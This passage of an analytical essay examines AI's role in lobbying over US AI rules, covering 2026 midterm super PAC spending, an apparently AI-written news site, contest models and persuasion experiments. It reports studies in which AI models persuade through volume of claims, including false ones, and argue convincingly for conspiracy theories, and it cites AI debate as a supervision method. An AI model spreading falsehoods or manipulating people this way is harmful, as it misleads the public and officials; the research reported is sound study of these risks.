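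The bigger difficulty is that the lighter-rules side does not always defend the status quo. New York, California and Illinois already have safety laws for large developers. To override them, that side needs Congress to pass a pre-emption law, which faces the same veto points. Supporters of stricter rules then only have to block, as they did in 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium. President Trump has tried to avoid the need for 60 Senate votes by issuing an executive order that aims to stop states from regulating AI. The advantage of blocking therefore helps the lighter-rules side against new federal duties but hurts it when it tries to override state laws.

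### What money bought in the 2026 midterms

Research on lobbying gives little support to the idea that the richer side simply wins. The best-known study, a 2009 book by Baumgartner and colleagues that cainhillier cites, found no meaningful relationship between how much a side spent and whether it succeeded. But if each side raises more money when its opponent does, their efforts can offset each other, so spending can matter a great deal and still show no link with success.

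In the midterms, two networks with opposed views on AI rules spent money in the same elections. NDTV Profit gives these totals for them:

| | Leading the Future (lighter rules) | Public First (stricter rules) |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Backed candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

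Both groups claimed success, but the Public First total is the group's own figure, and two of the races involving Leading the Future's candidates were still undecided at the time. Neither group clearly had less money than the other, which weakens the simplest version of the argument, that industry outspends its critics. Public First Action, the nonprofit in the Public First network, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News.

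Leading the Future's record looks much better, but mostly because of the candidates it chose, many of whom were in safe seats. In Senate races it backed Julia Letlow in Louisiana and Kevin Hern in Oklahoma, both front-runners with President Trump's endorsement (Fox News, *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*). It also backed Jay Obernolte, the sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, in his California primary. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) analysed federal election records and found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

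A group whose adverts had no effect could still match Leading the Future's record of 41 winners out of 48. If it backed forty candidates who each had a 95% chance of winning and eight who each had a 35% chance, it would average about 41 wins. These percentages are invented and don't show that Leading the Future's adverts were ineffective, but they do show that a group could have the same win rate without influencing any race. Measuring influence would require knowing how the same candidates would have done without the money.

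Leading the Future backed Aaron Flint in Montana's 1st Congressional District, a seat that Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* described as reliably Republican. He won the primary by 30 points after $877,000 of supportive adverts. His opponent, Al Olszewski, said in the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) that no grassroots candidate could compete with such money. But it is hard to tell how much the adverts helped, because Flint also had Trump's endorsement, which may have been worth more. In November he lost to a Democrat.

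Most of Leading the Future's candidates in competitive races lost, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*, which drew on reporting by WIRED. The most expensive failure was Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* reported that a new super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on her in the final weeks, in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. These defeats are poor evidence that the money had no effect, because Democrats did well nearly everywhere. The president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and voters were also angry about prices and the war in Iran, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*.

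The Bores primary is a cleaner comparison, since no national swing between the parties can explain it. Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, ran in a Democratic primary in Manhattan, and the two networks fought over him directly. By Sledge's slightly lower count, they spent $21.3 million on the race, out of $50.7 million on all primaries. His side spent nearly twice as much as Leading the Future, but he lost to Micah Lasher in June. Leading the Future's $8 million may still have caused his defeat, and he might have lost by more without the $15 million spent on his side. Endorsements and how well voters know the candidates also help decide a primary.

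Helping to defeat Bores may have hurt Leading the Future afterwards. According to NDTV Profit, the group's role in his defeat mobilised supporters of AI safety, and Greg Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation after an outcry from OpenAI employees. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) recounts an interview in which Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Losing candidates often make such claims, but the network did then become more cautious. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million in the bank.

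Helping candidates win does not guarantee their votes on AI, either. The group spent over $2 million on adverts for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who came out in favour of the kind of state regulation its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. On the other side, Public First helped to elect Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two of the country's most far-reaching state AI laws. A small number of winners who care about AI may have more influence in a committee than a larger, less interested group.

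The money could also work through fear. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the large technology companies, told WIRED that Leading the Future wanted to intimidate lawmakers out of taking risks on AI safety. If so, the money's main effect would be on bills that nobody introduces, which election results don't show. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, which works on campaign finance, told Scripps News that the spending "is absolutely working" and would bring results in the new Congress. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members to fear voters more than they fear the industry's money. Votes in Congress over the next two years will be better evidence of the money's influence than the election was.

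None of this isolates the effect of AI tools. Leading the Future described its strategy as broadcast, cable, streaming, direct mail and texting, all of which campaigns could buy long before language models existed. The midterms provide some evidence about whether money wins contests over AI rules, but almost none about whether AI makes that money more effective.

### How lighter-rules campaigns have used AI

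NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts in 2026, more than 90% of it in support of Republicans, as estimated by the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising. One advert showed the Michigan Democrat Abdul El-Sayed plotting with colleagues inside a Trojan horse, and he won his Senate race. But these were fights between the parties, and the estimate does not separate out adverts by groups that want lighter AI rules. Those groups' adverts have mostly not mentioned AI, according to Moore. The Los Angeles Times joked that their wording was so bland that it "almost seems" machine-written, but it did not report that AI wrote them.

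The best-documented case is The Wire by Acutus, a news site that appeared in December 2025. In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston described how Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, received an email in April 2026 from a "Michael Chen" asking for written answers for a story about an AI bill in Tennessee. Johnston could find no such reporter. He is not neutral, since he works for the Midas Project, which investigates AI companies, but much of his evidence was in the site's public code. The code included a form with a field for background information "for the AI to use" when writing, and a button that generated a draft. A detection program classed 69% of the site's 94 articles as wholly AI-written and another 28% as partly so.

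The articles seem to have had little human supervision. An automated reviewer flagged problems in each one, and whoever ran the site typically took 44 seconds between resolving the first problem and the last, then published about 10 seconds later. The reviewer's overall rating for 42 of the articles was that they needed revision, but the site published them anyway.

About 15% of the articles concerned AI, and they criticised state AI laws, Anthropic and AI safety advocates. One named the clients of a video firm belonging to the safety advocate John Sherman, and reported that the site had contacted each of them to ask whether they would keep working with him. A person could have sent those messages, but few newspapers would think them worth a reporter's day, so the article is an example of what cheap labour makes possible besides more articles.

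Who paid for the site is less certain. Johnston traced it to Novus Public Affairs, a Republican public relations firm. Its listed clients include Targeted Victory, a consultancy whose chief executive co-founded Leading the Future. Novus also has clients in pharmaceuticals and housing, and the site ran favourable stories about those industries too, so the AI articles may have been just one of several clients' orders. Futurism, in *Pressing Matter*, called the links to OpenAI circumstantial. Leading the Future and OpenAI both distanced themselves from the site, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026), and the site published nothing new after the story broke.

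Hardly anyone had been reading Acutus, and Johnston found only four Twitter posts that linked to it. As with the adverts, production becomes free but distribution still costs money. However, the site's files gave AI companies' web crawlers broad permission to read it, so its operators may have been writing partly for chatbots, which could repeat the articles to people who had never heard of Acutus. Nobody seems to have checked whether any chatbots did.

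Other covert publicity on this side has relied more on people. Lorenz and Johnston, in *A Pro-AI Super PAC's Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, linked several anonymous accounts that mocked AI sceptics to the network around Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit arm. Johnston says that one anonymous account attacked him personally with AI-generated posts. Critics, including Tech Oversight Project (2026) in May, have also accused the network of paying influencers for adverts without disclosing who funded them. If so, the network was paying to reach people who already trusted the influencers, an audience Acutus didn't have.

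Nobody seems to have documented a group that wants lighter AI rules using AI to write letters to officials about AI policy, or to choose which voters see which advert. Such use may be rare, or only hard to see. A Federal Election Commission complaint, covered in *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (Birnbaum, 2026), alleges that two of Leading the Future's affiliates sent more than 90% of their spending through newly formed Delaware companies with no public presence. If so, the published filings would show that a company received the money, but not who made the adverts or what tools they used.

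## The case that the effects cancel when both sides use the same tools

Leading the Future and Public First can rent the same language models at the same price. A model that can draft a good memo opposing a 72-hour reporting deadline can draft an equally good one supporting it. On this view, lobbyists will use AI to send officials more material, but it won't change which side wins.

Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) make this argument about lawyers in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*. AI makes legal outputs such as motions and contracts cheaper, but clients pay for outcomes, such as a good settlement. Winning a lawsuit depends largely on having better lawyers than the other side, so when both sides become more productive, each has to buy more legal work to get the same result.

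Curl and colleagues cite as a precedent discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit when the parties hand over documents to each other. Digital search could have made discovery cheaper, but lawyers also used the growing number of digital files to demand more documents or to bury the useful ones. One trade association of defence lawyers estimated that parties produced over a thousand pages for every page shown at trial. Large companies reported that their average costs in major lawsuits rose from $66 million each in 2000 to $115 million in 2008, though Curl and colleagues concede that the evidence is too weak to prove that digitisation was the cause.

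*Navigating the Lobbying Landscape* (2025) simulates two lobbyists with identical budgets and strategies who promote opposite views. The average belief in the population ends up near the midpoint whatever the other settings. But their effects cancel because the lobbyists were designed to be identical, unlike the two sides in the dispute over AI rules.

### A model of the contest

Economists often study such struggles with a formula that Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980. Each side's chance of winning is its share of total effective effort, meaning effort weighted by how much influence it buys. If S is the effective effort of the side that wants stricter AI rules, and W that of the side that wants lighter ones, then:

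chance that the stricter-rules side wins = S / (S + W)

Suppose S is 1 and W is 4, so the stricter-rules side has a 20% chance. These figures are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones. The table shows how the chance changes if AI affects the two sides in different ways.

| What AI does | S | W | Chance for the stricter-rules side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Triples both sides' effort | 3 | 12 | 20% |
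| Adds one unit to each side | 2 | 5 | 29% |
| Makes text work ten times faster, when text is 80% of the stricter-rules side's work and 40% of the other's | 3.57 | 6.25 | 36% |
| The same, with the 80% and 40% swapped | 1.56 | 14.29 | 10% |

If both sides triple their effort, their odds stay the same because the three cancels out of the fraction. Langtry (2022) uses the formula to model lobbying in *Inside the West Wing* and points out that the contestants could reach the same odds with tiny budgets as with huge ones. The extra spending is wasted, along with the time of the officials being lobbied.

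If each side adds one unit, such as a new staff member, the smaller side benefits more, and its chance rises to two in seven, or 29%.

In the text rows, if the stricter-rules side spends 80 of every 100 working hours on text and AI makes that work ten times faster, the 80 hours shrink to 8. The 20 hours of meetings and phone calls stay the same, so work that took 100 hours now takes 28, and the side gets 3.57 times as much done. The other side spends 40 hours on text, which shrink to 4, and 60 on everything else. Its work now takes 64 hours, so it gets only 1.56 times as much done. Although both sides use the same model, the stricter-rules side almost doubles its chance of winning. If the two sides' mixes of work were swapped, its chance would halve.

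Even if AI made text work instant, the multipliers would be 5 and 1.67, and the stricter-rules side would have a 43% chance. Most of the possible gain comes from the first tenfold speed-up, because after that meetings take up nearly all the time.

It is not obvious which mix is closer to the truth. A group with no money for airtime probably writes a lot, but the Center for AI Policy essays described good advocacy as mostly meeting people. A trade association, meanwhile, may employ lawyers who write all day. Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of how either side spends its working hours. An experiment that gave AI to neither side, to each side alone and to both would test more directly whether the effects cancel.

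Dickson et al. (2018), in *Rent seeking incentives in share contests*, note that economists can also read Tullock's fraction as a share of the prize, so that the stricter-rules side gets a fifth of what it wants every time. This reading suits a law like the RAISE Act, which kept its 72-hour deadline although Hochul weakened it. The effects cancel in the same way under both readings.

### Spare capacity and falling returns

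The text example assumes that a group can use the time it saves. A small group with a model could use it straight away to turn the eleven policy ideas that nobody had written up into draft bills. A trade association with ninety lobbyists may already send every note its contacts are willing to read. If AI triples the small group's effective effort and raises the large one's by only a fifth, S becomes 3 and W becomes 4.8, and the chance of stricter rules rises to 38%.

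However, somebody has to check and deliver the extra work, and large organisations have more people to do it. The American Association of Political Consultants surveyed 213 of its members in March 2026 for *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026). At firms with more than 25 employees, 61% said their firm paid for enterprise-level or custom AI tools, compared with 14% at firms with five or fewer. The larger firms were also ahead on agents, AI tools that carry out multi-step tasks with little direction, by 49% to 33%. The groups are small, so the exact figures are rough, but the gap in paid tools is too wide to be chance.

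Effort also has diminishing returns, so the tenth meeting about a clause probably persuades a senator less than the first. In the general version of the model, set out in *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024), a side's effective effort is a·x^r, where x is its raw effort, a is its efficiency, and r determines how fast its returns fall. If r is 1, doubling the effort doubles its effect. If r is 0.5, a side needs four times the effort to double the effect.

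If both sides have the same r, tripling both raw efforts still leaves the chance unchanged. Suppose instead that r is 1 for the stricter-rules side and 0.5 for the other, because the other side has already used up its best opportunities. S triples to 3, W grows only from 4 to 6.93, and the stricter-rules side's chance is 30%. With the two values of r swapped, its chance is 13%.

The size of any shift also depends heavily on r. In the text example, the stricter-rules side's effort grew 2.29 times as much as its opponent's, which raised its chance from 20% to 36%. With an r of 0.5 for both sides, the same advantage would raise it only to 27%. With an r of 2 for both, so that small leads mattered a great deal, it would rise to 57%, making that side the favourite. Nobody knows the value of r for lobbying on AI rules, so the model is more useful for working out which side gains than how much it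 gains.

AI may also replace skill instead of multiplying it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with 275 people, including elite competitive debaters, who tried to change strangers' minds about policy issues in text conversations. No person had a larger estimated effect than the AI's average. If both sides use such a system to do their persuading, the side that used to hire better persuaders loses that advantage. Suppose W was 4 because the lighter-rules side had twice as many persuaders and each was twice as effective. If AI made every conversation three times as effective as the stricter-rules side's used to be, S would be 3 and W would be 6, for a 33% chance. A richer side could still run more conversations, so its remaining lead would depend on how many people it could reach.

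### Attention, deals and the shape of the formula

Limited attention does not by itself undermine the argument that the effects cancel. A committee aide who picks six notes at random from a pile behaves as Tullock's formula predicts, however high the pile. The argument weakens when the size of the pile changes how she reads.

What happens in courts may later happen in legislatures. Curl and colleagues cite a prediction by Yonathan Arbel that AI will increase the volume of litigation two- to fivefold. Judges could respond by taking longer, delegating more to assistants or making it harder to bring a case. Legislators' offices could respond in similar ways. Delay would favour whichever side is defending existing law.

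Officials can also delegate the reading to AI. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports a Penta Group survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff. Six in ten said they used AI at least once a day, and 27% said it informed their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. An aide who asks a model for the best arguments on each side of a bill gets perhaps a paragraph for each, however many notes each side sent. That would reduce the advantage of the side with more effort behind it, though it would also give some influence to the companies that supply the models.

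Some decisions are more like trades than contests between two lobbies. In Langtry's model, a government with limited political capital faces many interest groups and concedes some issues in return for support it can use on others. Langtry's example is the Obama administration's health reform. The administration dropped provisions for importing cheaper medicines, and the drug industry offered $80 billion towards wider insurance coverage and paid for adverts backing the reform. Lawmakers could trade away a clause on AI in the same way, and then the number of memos about it would hardly matter.

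Tullock's formula also assumes that extra effort by the leading side always makes the trailing side's next unit of effort less effective, as Sorokin and Matros (2026) show in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*. This assumption may be wrong for politics. When S is 1 and W is 4, one more unit of S raises the stricter-rules side's chance of winning by 13 percentage points. When W is 8, it raises that chance by only 9 points.

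They call this suppression, but their model also allows for the opposite, which they call empowerment. If media outlets want favours from whoever wins, they side with the leader, and the trailing candidate's money buys less. If outlets want an audience, a visible lead makes scrutiny of the leader more valuable to them, and the trailing candidate's money buys more. Sorokin and Matros add that political advertising can become counterproductive when overexposure provokes a backlash. Alex Bores made a similar point about the money spent against him, but any backlash was too weak or too late to prevent his defeat.

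An older formula that Sorokin and Matros discuss makes each side's chance depend on the difference between the two efforts, while Tullock's uses their ratio. This reverses the main results. Suppose the formula uses a standard S-shaped curve, set so that efforts of 1 and 4 again give the stricter-rules side a 20% chance. Adding one unit to each side leaves the gap at 3 and the chance at 20%, so equal additions cancel. Tripling both efforts widens the gap to 9, and the stricter-rules side's chance falls below 2%. Under this formula, people who expect AI to multiply everyone's output equally would have to conclude that it greatly helps the stronger side.

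Which formula fits better probably depends on the task. Tullock's suits an official who samples from a pile, while the difference formula may suit a public hearing where everyone can see which side has the bigger crowd. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya found that all four of the main ways economists justify such formulas can produce the family that includes Tullock's. That makes Tullock's formula a sensible default, but it isn't evidence about how lobbying works.

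### Contests that are not zero-sum

In all these formulas, one side's gain is the other's loss. Curl and colleagues think this is less true of contracts than of lawsuits, because lawyers who negotiate before a dispute can add value for both parties. Merger agreements grew from 35 single-spaced pages to 88 between 1996 and 2016. John Coates argues that the extra length was a useful response to new legal risks, while other scholars reply that German contracts work about as well with fewer words.

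AI could help legislators in the same way. Before a vote, a model could find a conflict like the one Schruers described between age checks and limits on personal information. That would help both the people who want the law to work and the people who have to obey it. Equal gains in both sides' ability would then produce a better law, even if its odds of passing stayed at 20%.

An arms race can also leave both sides worse off. In litigation, the party with higher costs tends to accept worse terms. An advocacy group keeps its 20% chance only while it can match its opponents' growth, and that chance falls to zero if it drops out. Cheap models make it easier to keep up, but the group still needs staff to read what its opponents send and check its own replies.

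### When one side adopts sooner

Suppose AI triples the effort of any side that uses it, and the side that wants stricter rules starts with a 20% chance of winning. If only that side uses AI, its chance rises to 43%. If only its opponents do, its chance falls to 8%. Each side is therefore better off adopting AI whatever the other does. Once both have adopted it, the chance returns to 20%, so the first side to adopt has an advantage only until the other does too.

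In *How AI Could Drive the 2026 Midterm Elections*, Sanders and Schneier (2025) expected one party, probably the Republicans, to use AI far more than the other, which could produce "a systematic advantage". The consultants' survey shows such a gap, but the Democrats could close it fairly quickly. Daily use rose from 44% in 2025 to 64% in 2026 among Republican consultants, and from 28% to 49% among Democratic ones. Democratic use in 2026 was thus higher than Republican use in 2025, which puts the Democrats less than a year behind.

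The Democrats' delay seems to be partly a choice. According to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), the Democratic National Committee barred its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude, though it allows Gemini. Suitable products exist for both parties, and *AI and the Future of American Politics* (2025) lists several that help progressive campaigns with fundraising emails, adverts and research on opponents. Democrats are unlikely to stay behind for long if they believe AI will be essential. In a survey of 68 campaign professionals described in Anchor Change's *The partisan divide in campaign AI use*, 86% of Democrats expected it to be essential within one or two election cycles, compared with 65% of Republicans.

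The gap in campaign work doesn't extend to the whole workforce. *The Politics of AI* found that 30.1% of Democratic workers used AI frequently in early 2026, compared with 25% of Republicans, and that the difference was no longer significant after accounting for education.

Republicans used AI far more in adverts than Democrats, as Sanders and Schneier expected, but any advantage was too small to offset everything else that hurt them in November. The parties are also a poor stand-in for the two sides of the dispute over AI rules. Nobody seems to have compared how quickly the groups that lobby on those rules have adopted AI.

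If both sides end up with the same tools, a delay in getting them might matter little in the long run. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models a contest between a cyberattacker and a defender who both invest in AI. Under the model's conditions, the contest settles at the same point whoever invests first, though a late defender suffers more breaches before then. A delay matters more in legislation, because if Congress passed a pre-emption law while one side was ahead, the other side would have to get a repeal through every veto point, even after the lead had gone.

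A head start in persuasion is worth less if the decision doesn't come soon. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports that, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9.

### What cheaper persuasion makes rivals want

Even if equal tools leave each side's odds the same, they can change how each side tries to shape public opinion. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) begins with a single elite, such as a ruling party, that wants one of two policies and needs majority support for it. The elite can pay to move opinion, and each further point costs more than the last. Its preferred policy may change from one period to the next.

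Such an elite does best to leave opinion alone or move it towards an even split. When opinion is evenly split, a tiny push is enough to create a majority for whatever the elite wants next. Kunievsky calls this tendency towards an even split the "polarization pull". The cheaper persuasion becomes, the faster the elite moves the public in that direction.

This becomes more complicated when a second elite with opposite aims takes turns in power with the first. An even split in opinion is then dangerous for the elite in power, because the next one can tip it just as cheaply. The elite in power may prefer to push opinion into a "semi-lock", so far from the middle that its rival would have to spend more than the policy is worth to win back a majority. The lock is only partial because it also constrains the elite that made it, whose preferred policy may change.

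As an invented example, suppose each elite values getting its policy at 1, and persuading a share x of the public costs 25x². Persuading 20% of people costs 1, so a policy with 70% support is safe from the rival. If AI makes persuasion four times cheaper, the rival can afford to persuade 40% of people, and only a policy with 90% support is safe. If persuasion becomes more than 6.25 times cheaper, even unanimous support is not enough. In Kunievsky's longer simulations, high costs could leave the public fairly united permanently, while very low costs drove opinion to an even split because neither elite could deter the other.

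Both elites in the model face the same persuasion costs throughout, yet lowering those costs still makes a large initial majority less secure. In the dispute over AI rules, the stricter-rules side has the majority, since most Americans want more regulation. If the model applied directly, equal access to cheap persuasion would make that majority less secure, and the lighter-rules side has no comparable majority to lose.

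In the model, though, only the elite in power can move opinion in any period, whereas both sides in the AI dispute campaign all the time. Policy in the model also follows the majority automatically, which plainly doesn't happen in a Congress that has passed no comprehensive AI law. And opinion in the model stays where the last elite put it until somebody pays to move it again, but in the persuasion experiments about 85% of the AI's effect had disappeared within months. If people tend to drift back to their earlier views, a side that starts with a large majority is better protected than it is in the model, because its rivals would have to pay for the same persuasion again before every vote.

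## Does AI persuasion favour the side with the truer case?

Tullock's formula does not include which side is right. A side improves its odds by putting in more effort or by getting more influence out of each hour, whether or not its arguments are sound. But if an hour spent defending a true claim changes more minds than an hour spent defending a false one, then giving both sides an AI that can argue tirelessly helps the side with the truer case.

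AI safety researchers have developed the argument for this hope in some detail, though for a different purpose. In 2018 Irving and colleagues suggested supervising very capable AI systems by having two of them argue opposite answers to a question before a judge who knows less than either. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) states the core premise, that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. A liar has to keep a whole story consistent, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency, and the judge has to check only that.

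A lobbyist might tell a senator's aide that New York's RAISE Act makes every software start-up publish a safety framework. The other side can use a model to rebut this in one sentence, because the duty applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million, and the aide can look it up. But if the lobbyist says the act will drive AI companies out of New York within five years, the other side can't refute the prediction by quoting the act. Liars also have an advantage over honest advocates because they can make whatever claim sounds best, regardless of the evidence.

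### AI against skilled human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* provides the fullest measurement of how well AI persuades. It reports four experiments from October 2025 to May 2026, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers preregistered all four, recording their plans before collecting any data.

In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a stance on British policy from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging text messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The persuasive effect is the difference in agreement, in percentage points, between people who talked with a persuader and the control group. The AI systems were commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. On average, they were more persuasive than every kind of human persuader.

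| Human persuaders | Number | Their persuasive effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online survey workers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Debaters who returned after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional fundraising canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

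The AI faced strong opponents. Of the 1,154 survey workers who entered the tournament, only about the best tenth went on to face the AI. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the stances they expected to argue best, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations.

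During coaching, debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how much each of their conversations had shifted the other person's view, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. They improved by about one point, which could be chance.

Limiting the AI's speed and length made much more difference. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Human persuaders who relied on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

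The fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving people a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by less than 7 pence.

An advantage that comes from delivering more text more quickly could serve a bad case as well as a good one.

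### How much accuracy matters

An automated system picked out the checkable claims in these conversations and compared them with information on the web. The AI made about 37 claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. This does not prove that making more claims is more persuasive, because 13 averages are few and a persuader who makes more claims may differ in other ways. But it gives no sign that the persuasion came mainly from the true claims.

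Listeners barely noticed false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation with listeners' feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up (r = 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). False claims were also as strongly associated as true ones with listeners feeling they had learned a lot.

An earlier and much larger set of experiments found that the methods that made AI models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and checked 466,769 claims for accuracy. Further training for persuasion raised a model's effect by up to 51%, and changing its instructions raised it by up to 27%. The best instruction was to argue with plenty of facts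 and evidence, which produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

A campaign could therefore spread more falsehoods without anyone deciding to lie, just by testing several versions of a chatbot and keeping the one that changed the most minds. This would not take much money. In one of the successful methods, the model produced at least twelve possible replies at each turn, and a second model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as a much larger commercial model. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which would favour whichever side has better data on voters, added less than one point.

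Both sides of the AI dispute are tempted to make false claims, but some groups risk more by doing so than others. A nonprofit whose staff meet the same committee aides every month could lose its access if an aide catches it in a falsehood. An anonymous site like Acutus has little reputation to lose. Either side could set up both kinds of organisation.

Adding more facts to a conversation doesn't always make it more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave several models the fact-heavy instruction that Hackenburg and colleagues had found most effective. It made Claude and Grok slightly more persuasive, but cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from 17 points to 13. So the link between the number of claims and persuasion may depend on the model, and perhaps the loss of accuracy that comes with more claims does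 too.

### The same model for and against the truth

In most of these experiments, the models argued about policy, where people can reasonably disagree. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) studied conspiracy theories, where the right answer is clearer. Each of the 2,724 American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and OpenAI's GPT-4o was randomly assigned to argue for or against it.

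In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 13.7 points when it argued for them and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against them, a difference that could easily be chance. In the second experiment, the ordinary public version raised belief by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. People also rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger, and as containing more new information, than the arguments against them.

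On average, truth had no advantage, though there were two hints of one. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against a theory shifted by 40 points or more, compared with 8% of those who heard the case for it. And when a second AI conversation corrected the false claims, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. However, the researchers had just told them that the first AI might have misled them, and a campaign's reply would not come with that introduction.

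The third experiment added an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. GPT-4o still lowered belief by 11.2 points, but raised it by only 4.8. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it failed to do so. Sometimes it began by making the case, then argued against it as it brought in accurate facts.

If lobbying worked the same way, the effect on a policy contest would be large. Suppose the stricter-rules side has a 20% chance of winning, as in the earlier example, and each hour of its work becomes about 2.3 times as effective (11.2/4.8) because its case is the true one. Its chance would rise to 37%. If the lighter-rules side had the true case and its work became more effective by the same factor, the chance of stricter rules would fall to about 10%.

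That calculation overstates the advantage of the truer side, partly because campaigners write their own instructions, and one who wants to mislead will leave out the instruction to be accurate. The company that supplies the model could impose that instruction on all users, which is one of several ways suppliers could influence the contest.

People can also mislead with true facts, which psychologists call paltering. Most of GPT-4o's claims in favour of conspiracy theories were accurate even without the instruction, and the 4.8 points that remained came largely from selecting and arranging true material. Political campaigns do this all the time. A campaigner for lighter rules could truthfully say that New York, California and Illinois impose different duties on AI developers, without mentioning that a company could probably satisfy all three at once. Someone campaigning for stricter rules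 could cite the fact that most Americans want more regulation of AI but leave out that most do not trust the government to regulate it.

A truthfulness instruction is also easy to apply to conspiracy theories, because GPT-4o's training data included an enormous amount of writing on, for example, why the moon landings were not faked. No comparable record exists on whether a 72-hour reporting deadline makes a catastrophe less likely, so a model told to be truthful could probably argue either side without breaking that instruction.

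### Two AIs before one judge

Participants in all these experiments heard from only one persuader at a time. The hope that truth will win depends on someone rebutting false claims, so the most relevant tests have two AIs argue opposite sides before the same judge.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed whether factual claims about the disease were true, such as a claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical ones. They gave a first answer, questioned either two copies of GPT-4o that argued opposite sides or one copy that argued a randomly chosen side, and then answered again.

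*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The judges were members of the public, and the topics were scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. Each debater made three contributions of up to 100 words. In both experiments, people became more accurate after hearing a debate, but not after hearing a single adviser.

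| Judges' accuracy, before and after | Two AIs debating | One AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% to 57.6% | 51.3% to 48.8% |

These gains support the hope, but they are modest. Carro and colleagues chose their judges so that about half began with a mistaken general belief about the topic, and a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. After reading a debate between two of the strongest models then available, the judges were still wrong about four times in ten.

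In the COVID-19 experiment, a single adviser turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 23% of sessions with judges who held mainstream views, while a debate did so in 9%. Even without an opponent, the adviser was more persuasive when right. Judges adopted the adviser's answer 75% of the time when only the adviser was right, and 51% of the time when only the judge was right.

A legislative hearing with a witness from each side is something like the debate in these experiments. A campaign's advert, text message or chatbot is more like the single adviser, which left people no better informed than before. The same AI could therefore help the side with the truer case at a hearing but not in campaign messages to voters.

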